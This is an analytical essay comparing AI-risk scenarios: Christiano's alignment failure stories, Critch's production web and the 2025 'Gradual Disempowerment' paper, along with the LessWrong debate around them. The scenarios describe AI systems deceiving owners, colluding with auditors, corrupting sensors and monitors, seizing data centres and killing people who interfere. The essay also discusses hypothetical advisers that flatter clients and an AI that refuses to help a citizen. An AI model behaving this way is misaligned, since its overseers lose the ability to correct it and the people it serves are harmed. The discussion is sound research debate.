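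Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by destroying a competitor that the same person also owns shares in. An AI that faithfully raised the share price might therefore follow the company's instructions and still harm the company's owners.

### Critch's automated chief executive

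Critch's main reply was that alignment comes in degrees. He thought it dangerous to treat an almost perfectly aligned system as perfect, because small errors compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. When Christiano pointed out that the passage about opaque "true objectives" seemed to describe the firms as misaligned, Critch said he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to accept "misaligned".

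Critch then described an automated chief executive in more detail than the original story had. At first it meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The meetings slow the company down and competitors get ahead, so the board tells it more and more often to act without consulting the directors. The AI may even warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the directors tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch calls the AI "highly aligned" because it follows the board's instruction to go faster, and he attributes the disaster to failed bargaining between boards. He conceded that he should have made this clearer in the story.

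Christiano said this system was plainly misaligned. To him, an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want was a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask. He argued that the systems in the story know they could do something much better for their owners but don't care.

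Both men have a point because they are describing different moments. The board's decision to give up its meetings fits the structural reading, since each board acts under pressure from the others and the AI follows instructions. The AI's later behavior is harder to explain this way. An AI still aligned with the board would presumably use its freedom to make money for the shareholders while leaving them enough air to breathe. Critch's answer was that the boards had let alignment slip gradually, so the later system's goals no longer quite matched theirs.

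This makes the story depend on the alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time lost by using an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. If the AI could stay aligned without the meetings, the board would not have to choose between control and speed. A commenter suggested that the dispute depended on how difficult the meetings were. Critch was right that the system was only slightly misaligned if one team could realign it in a couple of days, but Christiano's description seemed better if realignment took a large share of the effort that went into training it.

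### Whether competition would be strong enough

Christiano thought the cost of looking after people was too small to decide the competition. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and he saves only 95%. He estimated that his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third, which makes his point stronger.) Even this loss might not matter much, since taxes usually move far more from high savers to low savers. So unless single-single alignment turned out to be expensive, he expected companies that cared about humans to keep up easily.

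Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he expected trouble earlier. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares mostly about efficiency and power. The group makes its culture more productive and becomes too influential for the leaders to suppress, so the rival culture has to tolerate a similar group to keep up. Each change is too small to trigger an agreement between the leaders, but over time the two groups take over. Their members don't share humanity's interest in survival, but "their tech is aligned with them".

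This is Critch's clearest structural version of the story, because the dangerous values belong to people and the AI systems serve those people faithfully. He also thought the power-seeking groups on both sides would be good at cooperating with each other. Christiano didn't see why. If American widget-makers gave their best ideas to Chinese widget-makers, they would lose money to American firms that charged for such ideas, and competition would drive them out of business. He asked for a concrete form of cooperation that would help the production-maximisers defeat their host cultures. Critch answered that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but aligned companies could make the same ordinary bargain. Critch planned another post to sort out the confusions, and the two left the question unresolved.

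In a related objection, Kosoy argued that people with good single-single alignment could ask their AI systems to design more cooperative ones. She added that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to become cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. Another commenter asked why several automated chief executives wouldn't independently warn their boards and propose an agreement. Humans could still refuse the agreement, but these objections make it harder to attribute the failure to a lack of bargaining skill.

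Carl Shulman argued that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk" because governments could intervene. If their AI advisers did not lie about an approaching extermination, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everybody else. He thought there were few enough leading powers to make a deal, and that they could force companies to obey it. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of about $130 trillion for the world, and that the AI industry was even more concentrated.

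Critch personally estimated a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control of their technology this century until humans died out, and about a 3% chance at most that a single power would take over the world. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing for regulation.

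Another participant tried to rewrite the flash war so that the AI systems were mostly intent-aligned. In this version, leaders give the systems authority over military decisions because they mistakenly think the systems are good at making them. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats of retaliation, and a war follows. This avoids Christiano's objection about disloyal AI, because the systems make honest mistakes, but it requires them to be incompetent at their most important task. Shulman found it unlikely that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much power to systems that were so bad at forecasting the danger. His critic thought leaders might do it anyway, especially if competition hurried them.

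### Christiano's alignment failure story

A week after Critch's post, on 7 April 2021, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post, which he called "similar in many ways", reminded him to share it. An outer alignment failure means that developers train a system towards the wrong goal, while an inner alignment failure means that the system learns a different goal from the one they trained it towards. The machines in his story mostly learn what their training rewards, which is making things look good to humans.

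Machine learning systems take over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. People make a lot of money, but they gradually stop understanding the systems' plans and have to judge them by results. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy capture a city as long as the communications from it look fine.

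People respond sensibly by penalising systems for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. Each improvement works for a while, but it also trains the systems to avoid anything people will eventually notice. The monitoring then becomes so complicated that only machines can run it. Some systems warn of dangers, but people can't tell the real warnings from the false ones. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with permanent good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

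Competition matters in this scenario too. People could still shut everything down for a time, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and the United States does not want to fall behind China. Christiano also called the scenario somewhat unlikely. He deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he guessed that the scenario was at about the 10th to 20th percentile in each respect.

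Critch asked whether the failure lay in particular machines or in the whole collection. Christiano answered that "every single machine in the story is misaligned". He pointed to the financial adviser, which can predict that its client will be angry about the Ponzi scheme, and to the warning systems, which frighten or comfort people on request without honestly explaining the risks. He denied that the machines were trying to help and failed because of how they interacted. He also told Critch that intent alignment would be enough to prevent the production web, though he thought it would not solve some other existential risks from AI.

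Christiano thought every machine was misaligned, but he saw ways to prevent the failure in his own story besides building aligned systems. People might have seen the danger coming and made deals to avoid it, or they might have had wiser institutions or a competent world government.

One commenter thought the important difference between Critch's story and Christiano's was whether constant vigilance could work. Critch's remedies assume that, with less competitive pressure, people could keep slightly misaligned systems in check through oversight and good institutions. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a similar approach works for a while and then fails. Christiano chose the assumptions that make the oversight fail, so his story doesn't refute Critch, but it does show the problems Critch's remedies would have to overcome.

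Rohin Shah compared the stories in the Alignment Newsletter on 14 April 2021 and found them quite similar. Shah thought Critch framed the catastrophe more as a failure of human coordination, while Christiano framed it as a failure of intent alignment. In Shah's view, both failures made the stories much more plausible, and if either were eliminated or made much less severe, "the story would no longer seem very plausible".

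Critch agreed. On Shah's account, the structural and misalignment readings each identify one of two causes, and neither cause alone would be likely to produce the ending. Imagining that every AI became intent-aligned shows that alignment matters, but it can't rule out coordination as a cause, because a world with the same flawed systems and no pressure to deploy them might also survive.

They still differed on what researchers should do. Critch thought technology companies already had strong reasons to make AI systems do what the companies wanted, so an extra researcher would usually help more by working on bargaining and cooperation. Christiano replied that few people were yet working on the hard parts of alignment, and that companies might be content with systems that only appeared to do a good job. Shah guessed that technical work on intent alignment was somewhat more valuable at the margin,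 but thought that which problem a researcher found more interesting mattered much more. Critch welcomed Shah's point about interest, because his complaint was that almost everyone who worried about extinction from AI was working on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation.

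## What the 2025 paper took from the older posts, left out and added

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's 2019 post and Alexander's blog post twice each, once in the section on the economy and once in the survey of related work. They cite a 2023 paper by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the introduction and again under related work, where they also cite the 2020 survey by Critch and Krueger and a 2024 essay by Critch. Critch's 2021 post on the production web is not in the reference list.

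The citations in the economy section matter most because they support steps in the argument. The related work citations mainly identify who had similar ideas earlier, though they also show how the authors understood those ideas.

### Oversight and ownership

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano when they discuss human oversight of AI labour. His post, *What failure looks like*, supports the view that oversight will weaken, but for a different reason from theirs. He expected people to spot and improve failing proxies for a while, until that job "becomes too challenging for human reasoning" and machines have to take it over. The post never mentions wages or unemployment.

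In Christiano's story, training has rewarded AI systems for results that look good, so a manager reviewing an AI purchasing system's decisions could spend all week on the review and still approve a bad one. That manager needs better ways of checking the AI's work. In the 2025 story, the manager may understand the decisions well, but a competitor has stopped reviewing its own and now buys faster. Keeping up the reviews then depends on the competitor slowing down too, perhaps because a law requires it. The citation of Christiano's story therefore supports the conclusion that human oversight will decline, but not the claim that competition will cause it.

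Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* is the source for the idea that AI systems might come to own themselves. It comes close to this with an automated fund that replaces the shareholders. But Alexander thought that humans would remain the ultimate shareholders, and that an economy cut off from human demand would arise only by accident. His post is therefore useful for describing what self-owning companies might look like, but it gives little support to the claim that they are likely.

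Christiano puts "own" in quotation marks when he writes that investors will own shares in increasingly profitable corporations. They keep legal title, but it no longer gives them much control over what happens. This is closer to the 2025 argument than Alexander's post is, because people can lose influence this way without any change in property law.

### The production web at second hand

The 2025 paper cites the production web as it appears in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023). *TASRA* classifies large-scale risks from AI by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act as one group, and whether they mean to cause it. Critch and Russell use the production web to illustrate "diffusion of responsibility", in which many people build the technology and no one is uniquely accountable for the result. Kulveit and colleagues write that the story matches their own scenario.

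Critch's production web resembles the 2025 paper's account in several respects, since competition drives people out of the companies and the loss is hard to notice or reverse. The endings match less well, because Critch's companies always use up what humans need to survive, whereas the 2025 paper counts a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe even if people live on. The production web is also almost entirely about business. Governments appear in one version, mainly as regulators who relax their rules to attract investment, and culture has no separate part.

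The match also leaves out the dispute about whether the companies' AI systems were misaligned. Christiano's and Kosoy's objections appear directly below the story in the 2021 post, but the 2025 reference is to *TASRA*, which has the story without the argument. The category the story illustrates doesn't settle the dispute either, since there may be nobody accountable for a harm whether or not the AI systems involved were obedient.

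In his 2024 essay, Critch added that he expected human extinction by "industrial dehumanization", in which industries automate and gradually stop supporting human life. This is a stark version of the structural reading, and it shows that he still held that view three years after his exchange with Christiano. The forecast is not independent evidence for the production web, because Critch invented that scenario. It is also harsher than the 2025 paper's argument requires. In their lay summary, Kulveit and colleagues write only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes".

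### The disputed summary of Christiano

In their related work section, Kulveit and colleagues write that Christiano "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely". They then quote his short outlines of Part I and Part II. The second outline contradicts their summary, because Christiano writes there that patterns that seek influence can come to dominate a system and "cause sudden breakdowns".

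A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that Christiano's post includes a scenario of sudden disempowerment. The commenter thought Christiano was mostly arguing against stories in which AI improves so fast that it surprises everyone, including its creators, and was not ruling out a sudden loss of control to systems already known to be extremely powerful. Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, agreed and promised to fix the sentence.

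The latest version listed in the preprint's public record, dated 29 January 2025, still has the sentence. The abstract and lay summary of the July conference version don't mention Christiano, so they don't show whether the authors corrected it there.

The commenter was right, and the mistake comes from confusing how fast AI improves with how fast people lose control. Both happen fast in the usual picture of AI catastrophe and slowly in the 2025 paper. Part II of *What failure looks like* combines slow improvement with a fast loss of control. Christiano describes a "rapid phase transition" from the world of Part I to one in which humans lose control completely.

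The lay summary doesn't account for this combination. In it, Kulveit and colleagues say that most AI risk scenarios involve a sudden loss of control, caused by a sudden increase in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal. In Part II, an outside shock such as a war can set off the collapse without either.

If a slow decline can end in a sudden break, people might also get less warning. A government can track a steady loss of influence and decide when to act, but with a sudden break, the same figures might look tolerable until shortly before it happens.

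Still, this is one sentence in a survey of earlier work, and none of the paper's six claims depends on it. More importantly, the quotation stops just before the line where Christiano says these are the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Without that condition, the outlines look much more structural than the post does. Part I becomes a warning about measurement, and Part II compares machine learning to "competitive economies or natural ecosystems". A newcomer couldn't tell from the quoted lines that Christiano expected aligned AI to change the story.

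It was still fair for the 2025 paper to quote Christiano, because the outcome he describes is very close to its definition of disempowerment. He writes that people "ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory", and that by the time humanity has spread through the stars, our current values are only one force among many. The two works differ on what would prevent this outcome.

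Collins makes a similar omission in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, which calls Christiano's post a "precursor" to the 2025 thesis. In Collins's summary, people lose out because their reasoning "ceases to be able to compete with AI". In Christiano's original sentence, human reasoning can't compete with "sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception". Without those words, the sentence could describe an honest machine that is simply better at the job.

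### The stories side by side

| | *What failure looks like* (2019) | Critch's production web (2021) | Kulveit and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Training favours measurable goals and may produce systems that seek influence | Competition replaces slower processes that rely on people | Society needs human work and thought less and less |
| Goals of the AI systems | Poor proxies, or influence for its own sake | Production, in a form that drifts from what owners want | Whatever institutions reward, with no coordinated power-seeking |
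| Part played by competition | Punishes states that slow down | Keeps the process on course | Pushes companies and governments to replace people |
| Where it happens | Companies, police, legislatures and armies | Companies, with banks and regulators in one version | The economy, culture and the state |
| Why people don't stop it | They can't see clearly what is wrong, and the systems resist reform | They depend on well-defended companies | They have lost their leverage, and a remedy in one system can cause harm in another |
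| How it ends | Slow loss of control, then perhaps a sudden collapse | Human extinction as resources run out | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |
| Main remedy | Intent alignment | AI and companies that avoid harming humanity, and weaker competitive pressure | Monitoring, oversight, taxes, democratic reform and research on aligning whole societies |

### What the paper left out

The measurement problem is the most serious omission because it affects the paper's own proposals, such as tracking AI's share of GDP. That figure is a proxy for human influence, and Part I describes what happens to proxies when powerful systems have a reason to improve them. A company could keep a few managers on the payroll to approve whatever its software decides, and report their salaries as the product of human labour. If AI revenues were taxed, this would save the company money.

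The statistics would still have some use. A figure that nobody's income depends on is much harder to corrupt than a sales target, and a rough count of AI's economic role would be better than none. But Christiano also lists "appear to be prosperous" among the easily measured goals his failing society pursues. He would expect official figures to look good for reasons that have little to do with how well people live, and AI systems would probably compile many of those figures.

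Kulveit and colleagues keep a weaker form of the idea. They write that AI may amplify existing misalignments by optimising societal systems more powerfully, much as Christiano expected machine learning to strengthen an existing preference for measurable goals. They leave out his explanation of why good intentions don't help. In Part I, people try to build AI that serves their real goals but fail because they can train it only on what they can measure. The 2025 paper's account of the problem starts instead with what institutions reward.

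"Gradual Disempowerment" leaves out systems that seek influence on purpose, to argue that disempowerment could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". This makes the argument stronger, because it doesn't rely on the alarming assumption that AI systems will seek power. If it is right, humanity could lose control even if developers eliminated scheming AI.

Christiano's influence-seekers help explain why nobody can reverse the decline, because they defeat the systems meant to catch them. An account that assumes obedient AI instead has to explain why people don't simply order the machines to help them recover control. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains this by competition and by social systems' dependence on one another, and much of the later criticism is about whether that explanation is good enough.

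Leaving out influence-seeking also separates gradual disempowerment from takeover, two dangers that may be connected. One of the authors acknowledged on LessWrong that the paper had not fully worked out how they relate, and thought that gradual disempowerment made takeover more likely. Christiano had already connected them in *What failure looks like*, where he wrote that there "isn't a clean line" between an AI whose proxy has broken down and an AI that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. A society that has handed over most of its decisions is also an easier target for a system that seeks power. The paper also leaves out the technical precautions against influence-seeking. Christiano suggested, for example, that developers might avoid training a whole system on its final results alone, since people understand and control a system better when they know how its parts reason.

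The 2025 paper keeps only part of Critch's call for technical work on interactions among many AI systems. The 2020 survey, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, sorts research problems by the number of people and AI systems involved, from one person with one system to many people with many systems. In 2021 Critch argued that the last case was badly neglected and asked for research on bargaining and cooperation. The 2025 proposal for "ecosystem alignment" includes this work and much more, such as institutions and culture, but it is less clear what a researcher would do first. Critch's story of the automated chief executive at least raises a definite problem, which is how rival boards could agree to keep meeting with their AI systems and how each could check that the others were keeping the agreement.

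### What the paper added

The main addition is implicit alignment, Kulveit and colleagues' idea that companies, states and cultures served people because they needed human participation. The older authors described people losing control of institutions but said less about why institutions had served them in the first place. The idea gives Kulveit and colleagues a reason to expect trouble even when AI systems work exactly as their makers intended, because institutions can still stop needing people.

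Critch had part of this idea. In his production web story, the companies destroy what humans depend on only after they no longer need to appease anyone. Alexander focused on demand, arguing that chains of trade must lead back to a human customer. "Gradual Disempowerment" turned these observations into a general claim and applied it to politics, where a comparison with oil states gave it some historical support. Neither Christiano nor Critch had offered a comparable case.

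"Gradual Disempowerment" also gives the state a different role. In Christiano's post, police suppress complaints and generals' orders go unanswered because the AI inside those institutions is pursuing a bad proxy or seeking influence. In the 2025 paper, a government can keep full command of its AI and still become worse for its citizens, because it no longer needs their taxes or military service. Better alignment would fix Christiano's police force, but it might make the government in the 2025 paper more dangerous, since an automated army that always obeys would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

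That case is strong, but it does not clearly lead to the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, because somebody is giving the army its orders. If a small group of officials keeps control, the result is power concentration. The paper's conclusion also requires those officials to lose control, through competition with other states or through a culture that changes what they want.

Christiano mentions persuasion often, but always as something AI systems do to people to reach a target, as when a legislature invents reassuring stories. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a system with its own selection pressures. An idea could spread because AI systems copy it readily, even if nobody designed it to persuade and nobody benefits. They have less evidence for this than for their claims about the state, and their examples are mostly small, but the mechanism is new to this group of stories.

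The claim that failures in one system reinforce failures in another is partly new. In one version of the production web, countries relax their banking rules to keep up with their neighbours, so economic pressure is already reshaping the state. Christiano describes shocks spreading from one automated system to the next. Kulveit and colleagues studied these connections directly and found that a remedy in one system can cause harm in another. Critch's suggestion that people reduce competitive pressure doesn't solve this problem, because the government that reduces it may itself become a threat.

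### Christiano's investor under both readings

Take the investors in Part I of *What failure looks like*, whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

On the misalignment reading, the advisers are the problem. Suppose an investor pays for schools where the pupils learn nothing, and the adviser reports success because the investor likes to hear it. An intent-aligned adviser would report the failure and suggest a better use for the money. The investor would again have what Christiano calls "effective control over resources", not only wealth on paper.

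An honest adviser could still recommend the wrong school if it was trained only on quick test results, because it is hard to measure whether a school has improved its pupils' lives. The investor needs an adviser that can judge the real outcome or admit that it can't, and Christiano worries that trial and error won't produce one. If researchers did learn to build such advisers, this part of his story would end well.

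In the structural reading, the adviser is already honest. It tells the investor that the companies in the portfolio are removing people from their decisions, that human influence over the economy will shrink if this continues, and that companies with human review earn less. The investor can move the money into companies with human review and accept the lower return, or sell the current shares to somebody who doesn't mind how those companies make decisions.

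An invented example shows how investors can take good advice, become rich and still lose much of their say in what the economy does. Two groups each start with half of all invested wealth. The cautious group insists on human review and earns 8% a year, while the other leaves everything to AI and earns 10%. Both reinvest all they earn. After 50 years the cautious group has about 47 times its original wealth, but its share of the total has fallen from 50% to about 29%.

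One investor can't solve this by finding an even better adviser. The cautious group needs the others to accept human review as well, and each of them earns more by refusing. In a comment under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, someone speaking for the 2025 authors made the same point about AI systems that each represent one person. Even if all of them were fully aligned, they "won't necessarily be able to solve" the collective action problems that matter to people. The word "necessarily" matters because the advisers might still negotiate a deal their clients could not have reached alone.

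The example also depends heavily on how long review stays expensive. If the gap in returns closes after five years, the cautious group's share settles at about 48%. The 2025 argument works only if the cost persists or keeps coming back, for instance because each new generation of AI makes the old form of review too slow.

Another difficulty is that the investors who outcompete the cautious group are also people. If their AI systems do as they are told, these investors can decide what to do with the money, and some humans have gained power at the expense of others. For everyone to lose, the winners must lose control too. They might have delegated so much that they no longer know what to ask for, or anyone who stops to ask might fall behind. But their advisers are also honest and would presumably warn them before that happened.

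Tom Davidson pressed this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), concluding that the most convincing versions of the threat either rely on misalignment or leave power concentrated among humans. He somewhat allowed for a version between the two readings, in which AI has an intermediate level of misalignment but doesn't seek power. He compared this to Christiano's "going out with a whimper", perhaps with somewhat better alignment than Christiano had assumed. In the investor's case, the adviser would not lie or want anything for itself. It would answer the client's questions, put the encouraging results first because clients prefer them, and seldom mention that the client had stopped asking about anything else.

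## Would aligned AI prevent the outcome? The 2025 comment thread

The structural reading is harder to defend if an AI adviser would warn its client in time, and readers raised this objection almost immediately. On LessWrong, under the summary of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the failure was plausible if researchers solved single-single alignment with a minimal alignment tax. He linked to comments in which Kosoy and Christiano had made the same argument against the production web.

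Greenblatt's links also show that he considered the paper's claim similar to Critch's, which put it on Critch's side of the 2021 dispute. He added that even if alignment stayed unsolved, the paper's story differed in an important way from something like "We get what we measure", his name for Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

Kulveit objected to this kind of sorting in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, where he complained that clever readers flinch from the argument by reducing it to a story they already know. His examples were "a multipolar scenario" and a retelling of Christiano's influence-seeking patterns. He wrote that the top comment under the paper was a bit like that, though not the strongest case. He did not name the commenter, but Greenblatt's comment fits the description, since Greenblatt responds to the paper mainly by pointing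 to older arguments.

Greenblatt admitted that he had not read the paper in detail. Another commenter found it a bit sad that readers had responded so well to his comment, which gave a few opinions without arguments. One of the paper's authors disagreed, because Greenblatt had raised "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address in the paper". Greenblatt sided with the critic and downvoted his own comment.

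That exchange is good evidence that the objection comes quickly to an expert and that the paper had left it open, but we can't reliably infer from it how many researchers share the objection. Commenters are self-selected, a handful of them wrote most of this thread, and readers who simply agree have little reason to write anything. Votes on LessWrong don't distinguish between thinking a comment is true and being glad someone raised it. Kulveit thought the reactions he described were somewhat specific to the group over-represented there. One reader of his follow-up mentioned that a fairly senior employee of a large technology company, who doesn't appear in the thread, had passed on the paper's website in alarm.

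Readers of the follow-up also suggested that lack of time could explain the flinch. Kulveit thought the introduction took ten minutes and little effort to read, but one reader who knew the authors and much of the related work had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it easy to misread. If they were right, some of the early sorting into "Critch's story" or "Christiano's story" may reflect skimming more than considered judgement.

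### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt filled in his reasoning over several replies. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People who hold power, such as shareholders, board members and officials, ask AI systems what will happen under different ways of running their organisations.
2. The advice is good, because the systems are capable and trying to help the person who asks.
3. People act on the advice out of self-interest. If a structure would strip them of power, they choose another one.
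4. An AI that works for people can compete about as well as an AI that works for nobody.
5. So some humans keep most of the power, even if they never manage to cooperate with each other.

The step about competing draws on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with equally capable aligned AI could copy any plan an unaligned AI might use to gain influence, and so keep roughly their initial share of influence. Greenblatt accepted that there are objections to the assumption, but thought none looked existential once everyone had a very capable AI representative and humanity had protected itself against weapons such as engineered diseases.

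Greenblatt thought it plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during a very fast transition, even without misalignment. He also thought power might end up extremely unequal, and he worried about people using AI to seize it. He claimed only that these disasters would leave some humans in charge, and that the paper had described something else.

He accepted that the argument could fail in principle, since everyone could pursue power so destructively that nobody was left with much and something non-human took the rest. But he didn't see a plausible case for this, and he didn't think the paper had made one.

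### Whose AI would people ask?

Kulveit's main reply challenged the assumption that people would have an AI of their own to ask. Companies and governments, rather than individuals, build and deploy most AI. He expected that aligning AI with these institutions would lead to disempowerment, because they are much less aligned with people than they seem. He also thought such institutions could plausibly outlast human power.

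This is why he was confused by the link to Kosoy, whose comment he said answered "something slightly different". He was partly right, because in 2021 Kosoy and Christiano both assumed that some group of people, such as a company's shareholders, stands behind each AI. Kulveit was describing an AI that serves the company or the state itself, with no person whose interests determine what it should do. Saying that an AI should be loyal to its owner does not answer someone who doubts that owners are really in command.

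Greenblatt had an answer, though it wasn't in the linked comments. He agreed that a world in which every AI was literally aligned to something like a non-profit's mission statement would be in trouble, but he didn't expect people to set things up that way. Whoever runs an organisation now, formally or in practice, would give up their own position by handing it to an AI that served an abstract mission, and he thought nearly everyone would be too savvy to do that. A company exists to benefit its shareholders, who don't benefit from losing control of it, and he thought democratic governments were similar. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, the others could restrain them through the courts.

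Kulveit thought this gave individuals too much credit even today. In his description, a chief executive or prime minister partly follows the institution's logic, partly avoids gross harm to the people it is meant to serve, and partly pursues private aims. The leader gets status and money, and in exchange "serves the local god". The leader is mostly unaware of this bargain, and so sincerely believes in whatever the institution needs. Such a person might ask for advice on how to make the ministry grow without considering whether it should grow.

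Both accounts fit ordinary experience, since leaders absorb the aims of the places they work and also fight hard when a reorganisation threatens their own jobs. Greenblatt's argument requires only that some leaders resist in this way. Nobody in the thread offered the kind of case that would count against him, in which an institution's influence led its own rulers to give up power without any rival group of people gaining from it.

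Duvenaud described a middle case in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Officials disagree over whether its founding instructions should put world peace or domestic interests first, and the instructions end up a muddled mixture. Factions then compete to edit them until the system serves the growth of one power structure and permanently marginalizes everyone else. Greenblatt agreed that infighting could leave an AI with a goal seriously at odds with humanity's interests, and that this could be an existential problem. By his definitions, though, this is an alignment failure, because no person got an AI that did what they wanted.

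Krueger, another of the paper's authors, objected that humans decide too slowly. He argued that once software can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for humans to think will not survive. In his view, leaders who refuse on principle to give up control will lose out to leaders who feel powerful while they hand over one decision after another. He also expected ideologies that welcome the handover to spread.

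Greenblatt replied that Krueger had misread him as expecting people to keep making the decisions and only consult AI. An owner could let a loyal AI run everything, he argued, and that would be better than taking its advice. "Handing off decision making to AIs is fine", he wrote, because what matters is who gets to spend the profits. This answers the point about speed quite well, because Greenblatt's owners, unlike the board in Critch's example, can skip the meetings with their AI, provided it stays loyal without those meetings.

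### Would the advice be any good?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued both sides of the question in one comment. On the optimistic side, he agreed with Christiano that people don't want bad things to happen, so when an AI predicts one, they will ask what to do about it, and the answer may include new ways to cooperate. His pessimistic argument was a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences will not create it.

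Byrnes thought Christiano had "kinda" treated an unhappy ending as proof that the AI was misaligned, and had missed that a person can end up miserable or dead even when an AI follows their preferences. The person may prefer to avoid causing trouble, keep a cherished belief, or not think too hard about a subject, and the AI may respect those wishes. When a choice has one good result and one bad one, the person's "preference" also depends on which result the AI draws attention to.

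This is the thread's most direct challenge to reading the older stories as cases of misalignment. Christiano had called Critch's automated chief executive misaligned because it drifted from what its owners really wanted. But if what people want today conflicts with what they would want on reflection, there may be no single answer to what the owners really wanted. Whether intent-aligned AI would change the story's outcome then depends on which of the owners' wishes the AI is supposed to respect.

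Byrnes suggested, with reservations, that developers could build AI that puts a person's considered wishes, such as staying alive, ahead of the wish to be left in peace. This would rely on the wisdom of the developers, who are not reliably wise and would have to solve hard philosophical problems about which wishes count. An AI built to make people wiser would also manipulate them by design, which weakens the claim that humans are in control. Byrnes weighed the idea without reaching a conclusion.

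Kulveit had considered similar ideas years earlier and discussed them with Christiano. He suspected that they disagreed fairly deeply about this. In his picture, a person starts with conflicting values, each AI helps the person train a more capable successor, and the process can end up almost anywhere, including somewhere terrible. He granted that existing AI systems already extrapolate human values to some extent and that the results are sometimes surprisingly sane, so "maybe we will get lucky".

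One commenter thought the danger could easily be avoided by telling the AI not to follow anyone's values to a conclusion that gets people tortured or killed. This rule deals with the dramatic cases, but it does less to prevent a gradual loss of influence, where no single decision looks fatal and so none would trigger it.

Good advice may also fail to reach the person who needs it. Kulveit imagined an AI politely telling a citizen that society is on a path to disempowerment and that avoiding it would take massive government reform. The AI then says it can't help with anything destabilising, because overseers loyal to the government are watching, and offers mental health tips instead. He pointed out that current systems are not aligned to individual users in Greenblatt's sense, and that as far as he could tell nobody was seriously trying to make them so. In his follow-up he wrote that the AI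 people have comes from a company or a government and is not a faithful representative running in their garage, and that the more capable it is, the more powerful its producer is likely to be.

Greenblatt could say that this AI is simply misaligned with its user. But then "solving single-single alignment" takes more than a technical result, because developers must also supply AI that is loyal to its users, and governments must permit it. He partly concedes this in a later piece, *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025), where he proposes that the law should require AI developers to give outside firms deep access to their models' weights and training tools. Those firms could compete to align the same models with different users, without the security risks of publishing the weights. This is a political remedy for a problem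 he had earlier expected technical alignment to remove, at least for those who already held power.

A reader trying to explain Kulveit's view added that commercial pressure might produce AI that is superhuman at most paid work but weak at this kind of question, because developers have little data or feedback to train it on. The same reader also gave the opposite view, that if a general AI can't notice the danger, people have no hope of handling it and may as well work on something more tractable. That conclusion seems too hasty, since people noticed the danger in 2025 without help from a superhuman AI.

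### Would it help to act on the advice?

One commenter answered Byrnes with reasoning borrowed from Christiano. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world and humans control 99%, but the AI uses all its resources to influence the long-term future while humans use only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then have about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Humans would suffer this loss only once, and it wouldn't be fatal. The commenter argued that, similarly, people who ignore their AI advisers will lose influence while those who listen will keep it. If only 1% listen, human influence falls a hundredfold, which the commenter thought would bother some people more than others.

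Byrnes replied that this works only for things people can secure separately. If half of all decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against cutting back on oversight, and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues. He also gave an example based on the early COVID-19 pandemic. If half the officials in a government asked their AI how to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, and the other half asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing might well stay illegal.

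The reply shows that "keeping power" can mean two things. Greenblatt was thinking of power as something like a share of wealth, which one careful person can protect. Kulveit and colleagues also care about whether humanity can steer society as a whole, and a million people with secure fortunes may still be unable to stop something they all dislike.

Duvenaud accepted that solving alignment with designers' intentions might be enough. He thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If competitors can easily agree to stop a harmful race, things may go well, but if agreement is difficult, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". He was accepting Greenblatt's point that people would get good advice and understand it, but denying that understanding it would be enough to save them.

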